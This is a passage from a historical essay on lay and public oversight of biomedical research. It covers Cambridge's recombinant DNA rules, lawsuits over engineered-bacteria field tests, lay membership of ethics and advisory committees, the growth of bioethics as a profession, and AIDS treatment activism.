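Some scientists thought the rules held back their research. David Baltimore of MIT complained to the university's provost that the city forbade research that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, feared delays in Cambridge and took some important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare. Other Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space, but mainly because Harvard's P3 laboratory was unfinished.

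Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, acknowledged that no other place he knew of had such prohibitions, and that many biologists felt they were falling behind colleagues elsewhere. But he did not think the rules were too strict. He said that if scientists lacked organisms safe enough to use, they had a reason to create them.

NIH could enforce its guidelines only on institutions that took its money, so companies without federal grants could legally ignore them. According to Leber, Congress debated more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978 without agreeing on any. When companies began using the technique to make drugs, a local ordinance was often the only law that specifically governed their work.

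### Why Biogen came to Cambridge

Scheffler draws on internal documents from one of these firms, Biogen, which scientists from Europe, Harvard and MIT had founded in 1978. In January 1980 Biogen was looking for a site for an American laboratory. One investor warned that the biohazards committee would limit the company's activities in Cambridge. Biogen told the city that Cambridge was only a preference, but its American advisers privately told their European colleagues that the laboratory had to be near Harvard or MIT, which in practice meant Cambridge.

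Biogen's head of finance, writing from Geneva, accepted that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places. But he had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden were uneasy about the work. He wrote that Cambridge had already been through its dispute over recombinant DNA, while the communities around it were still uncertain.

Biogen's letter of inquiry also revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its own rules in 1978 while passing another ordinance. The biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could no longer operate. Biogen might have kept quiet if it had simply wanted to avoid regulation, but it helped the city write a new ordinance that also covered the large vats needed for manufacturing.

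Residents were less welcoming. A former member of the review board, who lived in East Cambridge, told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". The city reconvened the board, whose questions revealed that many buildings near Biogen's site relied on wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before pouring it away. It also accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused an annual public review of its permit, because the city could then shut down a site on which the company had spent millions.

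In April 1981 the council passed the revised ordinance eight to one, with Vellucci voting against. It replaced the yearly public review with a yearly inspection. Later rules were formally stricter but still gave companies some protection. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), permits lasted one year, but the city could refuse to renew one only after a hearing and a finding that the holder had seriously broken the rules.

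The rules did not prevent every accident. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president took water samples from nearby sewers and answered questions from city officials.

### Did regulation help the industry?

Scheffler's case that regulation helped also rests on a second firm, the Genetics Institute, which Ptashne founded. The company first chose a building in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, and one said that nobody needed a Nobel Prize to know that accidents happen. The city would not issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban, so the company left. It then opened a laboratory in Boston after another neighbourhood protest and a new ordinance much like Cambridge's. That site had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 the firm moved to Cambridge.

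These two cases are better evidence against the claim that strict local rules would drive the industry away than for the claim that such rules helped it grow. Firms that wanted to be near Harvard and MIT preferred a city with settled rules to neighbouring cities with none, because a city without rules could still impose a ban at any time. But the universities had drawn those firms to the area, and in California the industry also grew quickly in South San Francisco, which Genentech chose because it was worried about regulation elsewhere. Scheffler's study has no comparable university city without local rules, so it can't show that the rules made the industry larger. The evidence therefore doesn't establish Rice University's claim that the rules helped to make Cambridge a biotechnology capital.

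By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own recombinant DNA regulations, but this number is a poor measure of residents' influence. From the early 1990s an industry group, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, promoted a model ordinance based partly on Cambridge's. It gave local health boards, rather than public hearings, the power to approve projects. Banks and landlords also liked such rules, and asked the Cambridge committee for documents showing that a firm had passed its review. The review had begun as a way for worried residents to question scientists, but investors now also used it to make sure that residents would not object later.

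Politicians changed their minds too. Vellucci, who wanted the jobs and tax revenue, privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at a public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge. No residents turned up to oppose Biogen's expansion in 1982.

The city's legal position had meanwhile become stronger. In the mid-1980s the consulting firm Arthur D. Little challenged a Cambridge ban on toxic chemicals the firm was studying for the Defense Department. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the ban, ruling that federal law did not override stricter local health rules and that health officials did not have to give reasons for adopting them. A city could therefore stop a laboratory without giving it the kind of reasoned answer that critics of science had been asking for.

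### Who can sue a federal agency

Federal agencies usually have to give reasons, and people with legal standing can sue them if they don't. To have standing under the US Constitution, a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a definite injury that is fairly traceable to the disputed action and that a court ruling is likely to remedy. Courts also ask whether the law at issue was meant to protect the interest the plaintiff says was harmed. An organisation can sue over harm to itself or, more commonly, on behalf of its members.

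Until about 1970, judges generally required plaintiffs to show harm to their money or property. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. SCRAP* that harm to people's enjoyment of the environment also counts, and that nobody loses the right to sue merely because many others suffer the same injury. But the Court had ruled in 1972 that interest in a problem alone is not enough to give someone the right to sue.

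Legal standing therefore depends mostly on exposure to harm, and expertise is no substitute. A farmer could probably sue to stop a company from spraying engineered bacteria on a neighboring field if she showed that the bacteria were likely to reach her crops. A biologist a thousand miles away who had found a mistake in the safety calculations probably could not sue, although she might testify for the farmer.

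### Stopping a field test

Rifkin's organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. The act requires federal agencies to write a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that thinks its action will have no such effect must normally support that conclusion with a shorter document, an environmental assessment, which lets the public check the agency's reasoning.

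In 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, asked NIH to approve a test of engineered bacteria on crops such as potatoes. Natural bacteria on the plants helped frost form. The scientists had altered the bacteria to prevent this, and hoped the altered ones would displace the natural ones. NIH invited public comments and received none. Its advisory committee first backed the plan by only 7–5, with two abstentions, and NIH's director postponed a decision. The scientists then cut the number of sites from six to one, and the committee approved the revised plan 19–0. The director approved it in June 1983. The test would have been the first release of engineered organisms with NIH approval.

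Rifkin, another individual and three organisations sued that September. In May 1984, days before the test was due to start, Judge Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984). NIH and the university appealed. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit partly agreed with Sirica in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985).

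| Issue | Judge Sirica, 1984 | Appeals court, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| The Berkeley field test | Stopped it | Upheld the order until NIH completed an adequate environmental assessment |
| All other releases that needed NIH approval | Barred NIH from approving them | Set the order aside as too broad |
| NIH's decision in 1978 to allow exceptions to its ban on releases | Thought that NIH had probably needed to write an impact statement | Reversed this finding |
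| NIH's approvals of releases as a whole | Thought that NIH probably had to write a single statement covering them all | Reversed this finding, but told NIH to consider whether to write one |

Neither court found that the bacteria were dangerous, but the appeals judges decided that the plaintiffs could probably show that NIH had not looked carefully enough. In its 1976 impact statement, NIH had named the spread of engineered organisms as a possible hazard. Yet the judges found only one sentence about it in the record of the Berkeley test, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. It said that few living bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but nobody had considered what the survivors might do. The judges left open whether the test needed a full impact statement as well as an assessment.

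The university also argued that the plaintiffs should have raised their objections when NIH asked for comments. The court excused them because the issue was so important and NIH already knew about the risk. Judge MacKinnon disagreed on this point but did not dissent, partly because the issues were new and important. He could understand why the scientists had voted 19–0. He thought environmental documents were needed to satisfy "lay concerns", because the public did not understand the field and new experiments easily frightened people. He also worried that opponents of science would use such lawsuits to cause delay.

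MacKinnon underestimated the objection. The other judges had found a gap in NIH's work, not just in how it explained that work, and 19 expert votes did not fill it. He was right, however, that the foundation could have pointed out the gap two years earlier, when addressing it would have taken everyone less time.

The ruling did not cover every release. Judge Sirica had refused to stop NIH from approving experiments that private firms submitted voluntarily, because he doubted he had the power. The appeals court noted that companies were following the guidelines voluntarily and that some states and localities required them to. So local rules like Cambridge's covered some private experiments that this lawsuit could not.

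### Later suits without standing

The appeals judges in *Heckler* did not discuss whether the plaintiffs had legal standing, but standing became a serious obstacle for Rifkin's group in later cases. The group won a partial victory in May 1985, when a judge found fault with the Army's environmental assessment of a proposed germ-testing facility in Utah, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985). But in December 1986 another judge held that Rifkin and his foundation lacked standing to challenge how the Environmental Protection Agency regulated engineered pesticides, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). In a case about a licence for an engineered animal vaccine, the plaintiffs failed to show that it would injure anyone in particular, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's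 *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1988).

Groups like Rifkin's could also argue that an agency injured them by failing to publish an impact statement, because they then had less information to pass on to the public. The appeals court in Washington noted in 1991 that it had never accepted this injury alone as sufficient for standing in an environmental-review case, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1991). Around the same time, two Supreme Court decisions, both called *Lujan*, cut back the more generous standing that environmental plaintiffs had enjoyed, according to Major (2006). A campaign group that wanted to challenge a technology in court was now more likely to need someone whom a particular project would harm.

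## Reserved seats for lay members on oversight committees

Lay members sit on oversight committees because they are not practitioners. Reserving seats for them gives outsiders a right to be heard before any proposal arrives, whereas a campaigner who wants to sue must wait for a project that would harm someone in particular. However, someone else usually decides which outsiders get the seats.

### Four membership rules

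In 1972 Americans learned that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years watching Black men in Alabama go untreated for syphilis. Congress responded with the National Research Act (1974), which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Of its eleven members, "five (and not more than five)" had to have done research on human subjects. The other six were three lawyers, two ethicists and Dorothy Height, who led the National Council of Negro Women.

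The researchers could therefore lose a vote 6–5. But the members elected one of the five researchers, the obstetrician Kenneth Ryan, as their chair. The commission could only give advice, but Congress required the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to publish its recommendations and to give reasons for rejecting any of them.

Congress dropped the cap when it designed a later presidential commission on medical ethics. Under the law printed in the *1994 US Code*, three of the commission's eleven members came from research, three from medicine or health care and five from other fields, so members from research and medicine again held a majority.

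Institutional review boards have more power and may have far fewer lay members. Hospitals and universities run these boards, which must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. The Code of Federal Regulations' section on *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members, including "at least one member whose primary concerns are in nonscientific areas" and one with no tie to the institution. One person can meet both requirements, however large the board. A board cannot hold a full meeting without a nonscientist, but the other members can outvote that person. According to the National Academies, two national advisory bodies wanted the public to have at least a quarter of the seats. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* explains that lay people hold a third of the seats on research ethics committees in the British health service.

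NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC, began with almost no lay members. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, ordered NIH to add several. One of them, the former Arkansas congressman Ray Thornton, became chair, according to the National Library of Medicine. NIH later changed the membership rule several times. The committee's 2005 charter required a scientific majority and at least four members "knowledgeable in fields such as public health", the environment, ethics, law or public attitudes. These seats were for other kinds of expert, such as law professors, and someone who lived near a laboratory might not have qualified.

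Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, has the strictest rule of the four. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, the chair and deputy chair must never have been registered doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped to commission or fund research on them. People from these groups must make up "at least one-third but fewer than half" of the other members. If there are ten other members, exactly four must come from these groups, so lay people, including the chair and deputy chair, outnumber them two to one.

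### The Warnock committee and the fourteen-day limit

The British authority grew out of a government inquiry into in vitro fertilisation, the joining of egg and sperm outside the body. In 1978 a hospital in Oldham delivered the first baby conceived this way. The technique also left scientists with human embryos in dishes, and no law governed what they could do with them. In 1982 the government asked Mary Warnock, a moral philosopher who had led an inquiry into special education, to chair the new inquiry. The committee's sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist, explained the embryology to the others.

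The committee asked how people ought to treat a human embryo and left open the question of when life begins. Outside bodies had suggested limits on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive for research. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, around the time the nervous system starts to form, while the British Medical Association preferred 14 days.

The committee also chose a limit of 14 days. At about day 15 the primitive streak appears, a line of cells along which the body begins to take shape. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. In its 1984 report, the committee conceded that biology did not single out any one stage, but argued that a precise limit was still needed to ease public anxiety. Warnock later defended the number by saying that anyone can count to fourteen.

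Three members, including a professor of neurology, opposed all research on embryos. Four more opposed creating embryos specially for research. The disagreement was therefore not simply between doctors and scientists on one side and everyone else on the other.

The report also called for a licensing authority with substantial lay membership and a lay chair. Parliament took six years to create one. In February 1985 MPs voted 238–66 in favour of a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Meanwhile the Medical Research Council and the Royal College set up a voluntary licensing body. The 1990 Act made the fourteen-day limit law.

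An American government ethics board proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, before Warnock, the lay chair of the British inquiry, recommended it. The American proposal did not lead to a national licensing system. In Britain, Warnock's report was harder to dismiss as scientists writing their own rules, and this probably helped the limit survive years of argument in Parliament.

### Would lay members follow the science?

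Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar conference, was among the scientists who protested against Califano's changes to the RAC. According to the National Library of Medicine, they feared that laymen would not understand the complex scientific issues. *Dealing With Experts*, an essay in the magazine of Science for the People, argued that researchers' careers and faith in technology could make them too optimistic about recombinant DNA. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to researchers, but it does not show that laymen could understand the work.

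The RAC's later history is a better test. In 1984 NIH appointed a working group to prepare for the first attempts to treat patients by changing their genes. The matter was urgent because a Californian researcher had already tried this prematurely on two patients abroad. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) lists the group's fifteen members, of whom seven were laboratory scientists or clinicians and eight, including Walters, were ethicists, lawyers and policy experts.

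The hardest question was whether to consider germline changes, which patients would pass on to their children. In June 1983 Jeremy Rifkin published a letter opposing them, signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians. The group did not formally take up the question until 1 April 1985. Over lunch that day, Susan Gottesman, a laboratory scientist, drafted a paragraph with James Childress, an ethicist, and Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken at Asilomar. Under their draft, the RAC would not "at present" consider proposals for germline changes but would consider treatments that altered only a patient's non-reproductive cells. W. French Anderson, a gene therapy researcher, tightened the wording after lunch.

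The RAC approved a fuller version of the rule a month later, and its substance lasted until 2019. In 2015 NIH's director quoted it when explaining why the agency would not fund gene editing in human embryos. The non-scientists had evidently followed the science well enough to help write a workable rule, but they were mostly professors, and several belonged to the new profession of bioethics. The rule also lasted partly because, for most of that time, nobody had a precise way to make the changes it excluded.

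Patients and citizens have had votes since 2006 on the Canadian committees that recommend which medicines public insurance plans should cover. Boothe (2021), in *(Re)defining legitimacy in Canadian drug assessment policy*, compared what the committees' expert members said soon after the change with interviews from later years. The experts at first worried that public involvement would weaken the science. The later group more readily accepted it as a source of legitimacy, though many still worried about bias and wanted patients' evidence to meet scientific standards. Boothe could not tell whether individuals had changed their minds or new people had joined. The comparison measures the experts' attitudes, and only indirectly how well the lay members understood the evidence.

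### What lay members do on ethics boards

Berg's worry applies better to institutional review boards. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, recorded 17 meetings at large American research centres. Boards assign each application to designated reviewers, including a lead reviewer. Community members, who have no tie to the institution, seldom took the lead and were hesitant to do so. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles. But when they were not reviewers, they played a much greater part in the discussion.

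The community members also raised different subjects from their colleagues. As reviewers, they paid more attention to confidentiality, and in the general discussion they concentrated on the information patients received in the consent form. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a nonscientific view of a study more than they represented a community.

In two studies, most lay members described their role mainly in terms of consent forms. Sengupta and Lo interviewed 32 lay members from 11 review boards for *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*, and 94% said their main contribution was simplifying consent forms. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey of NIH's own boards, nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists called reviewing consent forms their primary duty.

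Lay members give different accounts of how scientists treat them. In Sengupta and Lo's interviews, 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected, although 94% reported good experiences with the scientists. The nonscientists at NIH felt that their colleagues listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*. The 14 NIH boards averaged two nonscientists each, and it may be easier to speak up when someone else in the room has the same role.

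It is harder to establish whether lay members change decisions. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman (2012) interviewed 46 people who helped run or served on review boards. One chair said his board gave extra weight to community members' opinions on whether to postpone a study: "If the consent form isn't clear, it'll get tabled." Other boards asked community members to check the form only as a formality. Almost all the interviewees were chairs, administrators or regular members, so the study mainly shows how others see lay members.

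Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, examined 38 studies from around the world. They found little evidence about which mix of members makes a board effective. Several studies reported that scientists and doctors dominated the discussion, and most lay members relied heavily on them for everything except the consent form.

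Better consent forms matter, because patients who cannot understand a form cannot make a real choice about signing it. But a clear form does not make a badly designed or needlessly dangerous study acceptable, and lay members usually leave judgements about design and risk to the scientists. This partly supports Berg. Boards probably make the problem worse by giving many lay members little training and no explanation of their role. One study in the review found that nonscientists on ethics boards saw themselves as lacking expertise, while people on separate community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities.

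### How seats lose force

An institution that appoints its own overseers can pick people it already knows. Klitzman found that boards often recruited community members by word of mouth. One was a retired research director, and another had been the board's administrator and now managed the office of a company whose studies the board reviewed. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes taking such a seat after talking with his own doctor, who headed the board. He had been a research scientist for more than fifty years and had served on review boards for 25 of them.

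Someone like Butcher may review studies very well, but he does not bring a layman's view. The American rule allows this because it depends on a person's present ties to the institution, whereas the British Act also counts what people used to do. SACHRP's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist*, from the federal advisory committee on human research protections, pointed out that two agencies defined even the word "nonscientist" differently under almost identical rules.

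The number of seats matters too. A small lay minority can decide a vote only when the scientists split, and otherwise has to rely on persuasion. Even a lay majority may lack influence if officials can ignore the result. The National Commission had a majority of non-researchers but could only advise. Review boards can stop a study but may legally have only one lay member. The HFEA has both a lay majority and the power to refuse a licence, which makes it the strongest of the four examples.

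### The end of the NIH committee

NIH set up the RAC in October 1974 in response to public concern about the safety of recombinant DNA, according to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*. By the 1990s the committee mainly reviewed gene therapy trials in public. In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, decided to abolish it. BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise* reported that, under pressure from Congress and bioethics advocates, he proposed a smaller committee instead.

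The RAC lost power in 1996, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took over sole responsibility for the regulatory review of gene therapy trials, as Walters and colleagues explain. Researchers could then submit their plans to the FDA confidentially. The RAC still discussed novel trials and serious accidents in public, but increasingly as an adviser to the FDA.

NIH abolished the RAC in 2019 and replaced it with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC. The new committee advised on the areas of biotechnology that NIH asked it about, but did not take over the public review of individual trials. Its rules, unlike the RAC's, did not guarantee seats to people from outside science.

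| Rule | Size | Scientists | Seats for people from law, ethics and similar fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC, 1996 proposal | 15 | At least eight | At least four |
| RAC, 2005 charter | Up to 21 | A majority | At least four |
| NExTRAC, 2025 charter | Up to 25 | A majority | None guaranteed |

The 2025 charter of NIH's Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) allows lay members to join "as needed". NIH did appoint some, and the last members included a law professor, a political scientist and the chair of the board of an Alaska Native health organisation. But these appointments were at the discretion of NIH's director, who could have filled every seat with scientists.

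In May 2025 NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told members by email that he was ending the committee, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. NIH still filed a new charter on 24 September, and the committee met for the last time five days later. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows that the committee discussed a draft report on involving the public in the design of clinical research. Bhattacharya praised the report for addressing public trust, a top priority.

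The closure was part of a much larger cut that followed an executive order in February 2025. An analysis by the journal *Nature*, republished as Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, found that the Trump administration had ended more than 100 science advisory committees. The Department of Health and Human Services closed 77 of them in 2025, up from two in the 2024 fiscal year. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* counted 75 closures, 49 of them at NIH, among the department's 273 committees. Its list included the committee that had tried to clarify the meaning of "nonscientist".

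The White House called the committees redundant and said they had done little to inform policy. Some scientists agreed that a few had outlived their purpose. But that defence is weak for a committee on long COVID, which the government closed before it had met. One of its members was Netia McCray, who has the disease. She told Michigan Public that she had hoped her experience as a patient could help others (*The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, 2026).

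The department's remaining committees also became less open. They held 91 public meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous decade, according to Scientific American. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., kept the federal vaccine committee but dismissed all 17 members and said their replacements would bring outside scrutiny. Medical organisations objected that some of the new members had a history of promoting doubts about vaccines. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the appointments because they probably broke a law requiring such committees to be fairly balanced. An official can cite the need for outside scrutiny to justify appointing outsiders who agree with him, and a rule that only reserves seats for outsiders would not prevent this.

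Britain's authority has been harder to remove. It exists under an Act of Parliament, so ministers could not have closed it without legislation. They proposed abolishing it in 2010 but kept it after a public consultation. It was still issuing licences in June 2026, when it revised its *Standing orders* (2026).

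## Outsiders who became recognised experts: bioethicists and AIDS activists

Lay members of oversight committees often leave technical judgements to the scientists, and an official can close their committee. The AIDS activists of the 1980s and the scholars who founded bioethics won a more lasting say in medicine by becoming experts themselves.

### How bioethics became a profession

For much of the twentieth century, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. To them, this roughly meant doing competent work in the patient's interest, as Muehlhauser explains in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a study written for a philanthropic funder.

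New machines then raised questions that medical competence could not settle. Hospitals had too few dialysis machines for everyone whose kidneys had failed, so somebody had to choose who would get treatment. Ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, which made it unclear when a patient had died.

Scientists held many meetings in the 1960s about technologies such as birth control and genetic engineering. The sociologist John Evans (2022) writes in *A Critical History of Bioethics* that their main question was where these technologies should take humanity. (He is not the Evans who worked with Collins on expertise.) Theologians regarded that question as their own and challenged the scientists' right to set society's goals.

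Research scandals led the government to get involved. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published a list of experiments that had endangered patients without their consent. In one, researchers testing another treatment withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections. The Alabama syphilis study became public in 1972. Beecher was a dissenting insider. In *Making Modern Medical Ethics*, Baker gives doctors like Beecher much of the credit for the new field of bioethics, along with civil rights leaders and feminists.

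Foundation grants let scholars work on bioethics full time. In 1969 Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded the Hastings Center in New York State, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and other donors. It ran workshops and started what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

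When Congress told the National Commission to identify ethical principles for research on people, the new centres could supply the experts. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute wrote most of the commission's Belmont Report (1978). He also wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress, who later helped draft NIH's rule on germline changes.

### Why American doctors lost control of medical ethics

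The philosopher Robert Baker argued in *Before Bioethics* (2013) that scandals and new machines cannot fully explain the rise of bioethics in America, because European medicine had both. He thinks organised medicine in the United States had given up its moral authority.

The historian James Mohr, in *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, summarises how leaders of the American Medical Association (AMA) used its code of ethics in the late nineteenth century to persecute rivals, including well-educated homoeopaths. Members revolted, and from 1903 the AMA left each doctor to interpret its principles for himself. It kept this policy into the 1970s, so legislators, judges and officials who wanted moral guidance had to look elsewhere.

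According to Baker, bioethicists mattered less in Europe because medical organisations there had kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated with legal authorities over euthanasia without giving bioethicists a major role. Britain's National Health Service covertly limited dialysis to younger patients, and no bioethicists protested.

American medical schools once paid little attention to medical ethics, according to Baker's figures, which Muehlhauser quotes. Of the 94 schools that responded to a 1972 survey of 102, none required a course in medical ethics and 15 taught no medical ethics at all. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics in the first two years. Publishers had produced no textbooks for lack of a market, so teachers used Beauchamp and Childress. Hospitals changed quickly too. Only 4.3 percent of the more than 400 larger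 hospitals surveyed in 1983 had an ethics committee. According to Baker, 60 percent of hospitals had one in 1985, after a presidential commission had published a model law for creating such committees.

These figures are good evidence that American doctors had neglected medical ethics and that bioethicists took over the teaching of it. They are weaker evidence about Europe because they include no European schools. Britain also fits Baker's comparison less well from the 1980s, when philosophers, lawyers and social scientists began to help regulate matters that doctors and scientists had long controlled, according to *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*. Mary Warnock's inquiry into embryo research is one example. British doctors seem to have delayed the outsiders but not excluded them permanently. The delay harmed older patients with kidney failure, who could hardly contest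 an unannounced rule.

According to Mohr, Baker argues that these particular outsiders filled the vacancy because their ideas were useful to doctors and officials. The concept of brain death and strict rules on informed consent let hospitals continue their work with some legal protection. Mohr objects that the book reveals little about how much formal ethics changed what ordinary doctors did.

### Patients who learned the science

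AIDS activists had no such vacancy to fill, because researchers and regulators firmly controlled drug trials. In 1985 AIDS had no proven treatment, so couriers bought the experimental drug ribavirin for two dollars a box in Mexican border towns and took it past US customs to patients, as the sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996).

One of these smugglers, the business consultant Martin Delaney, had joined a trial of a hepatitis drug. It cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet, and researchers stopped the trial because they thought the drug too toxic. Delaney thought the cure was worth the damage. He therefore disagreed with the protections introduced after the research scandals, which kept patients away from dangerous drugs even if they wanted to take the risk.

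Activists had to understand the rules to change them. John James, a former computer programmer, started the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News* in 1986 and warned readers that relying only on official institutions for information was "a form of group suicide". Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, joined the protest group ACT UP in New York. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how Harrington stayed up one night listing every word he needed to learn. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members.

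The virologist Douglas Richman said that Harrington's first talk to researchers contained errors for which he would have punished a medical student, but he later called Harrington a "very sophisticated" contributor. Activists like Harrington had gained interactional expertise, and they also knew what patients would tolerate. Researchers needed that knowledge to get people to join their trials and follow instructions.

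The main dispute was over "clean" data. Many researchers wanted trial patients to resemble one another and take no other medicines, so they could attribute any difference in health to the drug. Terry Sutton had an eye infection that threatened to blind him, but he could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. Activists argued that such rules made trials less reliable, because desperate patients lied to get in or secretly took other medicines.

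AIDS activists had allies among the experts. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on clinical trials, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which aim for clean comparisons, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the varied patients whom doctors actually treat. Activists favoured pragmatic trials and argued that letting in more women, drug users and members of minorities would be fairer and would also make the results apply to more of the people who would eventually take the drug.

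Cheating may have been rarer than some activists believed. In a large trial of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, blood tests of patients given the placebo suggested that very few were taking other people's AZT. But Sutton's exclusion was a problem even if every other patient followed the rules.

### What the activists won

In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, backed an idea from ACT UP called the parallel track. Patients who could not join a trial of a promising drug would get it free while the trial went on. Researchers still completed their trials, although critics had feared that nobody would volunteer for them. Epstein describes several other changes that activists helped bring about.

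| Subject | Earlier practice | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of drugs | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually waited for fuller evidence of benefit | Accelerated approval let some drugs reach patients sooner, with more studies afterwards |
| Entry to trials | Many trials turned away people with abnormal laboratory results | Researchers loosened the entry rules |
| Other medicines | Researchers could expel patients who took them without permission | More trials allowed patients to take them |
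| Women of childbearing age | Researchers largely excluded them from trials | In 1993 the FDA said it would insist on including them in nearly all applications for new drugs |
| Definition of AIDS | It left out conditions that only women get | The Centers for Disease Control widened it |

Activists found it harder to win seats on the committees that planned the trials. In late 1989 ACT UP members walked uninvited into a meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the federal research network. Officials offered them a separate advisory group, but the activists wanted to join the committees that chose the studies. In May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at NIH headquarters, and police arrested 82 of them. Fauci eventually opened all the network's meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a regular seat on one of its committees, and activists became full voting members.

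The share of white people among the network's new trial participants fell from 82 percent in 1988 to 56 percent in 1994. The ratio of men to women fell from about 13:1 to about 5:1. Epstein thinks activists made officials see change as necessary, though he does not give them all the credit.

One of their successes later looked doubtful. Activists wanted the FDA to judge drugs by their effect on patients' CD4 counts, the number of certain immune cells in the blood, because waiting to see who fell ill or died took much longer. The FDA accepted this measure in 1991 and used it to license a two-drug combination in 1992. The Concorde trial then suggested that CD4 counts were a poor guide to whether a drug helped patients. Donald Abrams, a researcher who advised the FDA, complained that the activists had set AIDS research back ten years. Epstein calls this an exaggeration and points out that slower,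 stricter trials might have failed to recruit patients. Still, the activists' technical knowledge had not stopped them from pressing for a measure that proved unreliable.

### Expert activists and everyone else

As some activists became experts, they grew distant from the rest of the movement. Gilbert Elbaz, who studied ACT UP in New York, distinguished "lay expert" activists from "lay lay" activists. Most of the lay experts were well-educated white men, like many of the scientists they argued with.

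ACT UP's San Francisco chapter split in 1990. One side, mostly gay white men with HIV, wanted to concentrate on getting drugs to patients. The other side, which included many of the women and people of colour, also wanted to fight inequality in health care. In New York, members of the women's caucus proposed that activists stop meeting government officials for six months. The leading treatment activists had only just won their seats and were baffled by the proposal. They soon left to form the Treatment Action Group.

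Activists who had become experts also began to exclude others. Jason Heyman, who wanted to discuss alternative treatments at a meeting of the community representatives, recalled that a prominent activist told him to leave the room. Epstein calls this boundary work. It would have been reasonable to concentrate on the most promising treatments, but sending Heyman out kept others from hearing his case.

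The split weakened the experts' claim to represent others more than their claim to expertise. Whether Harrington's criticisms of a trial were sound did not depend on who had chosen him. But Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, told Epstein in an interview, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

### How bioethics narrowed the debate

Bioethicists had also moved closer to the institutions they advised. John Evans argues that as they did so, they stopped debating what medicine should aim for and asked only whether particular methods were acceptable. The scientists at Asilomar had narrowed their discussion similarly, but in medicine the new framework came largely from outsiders.

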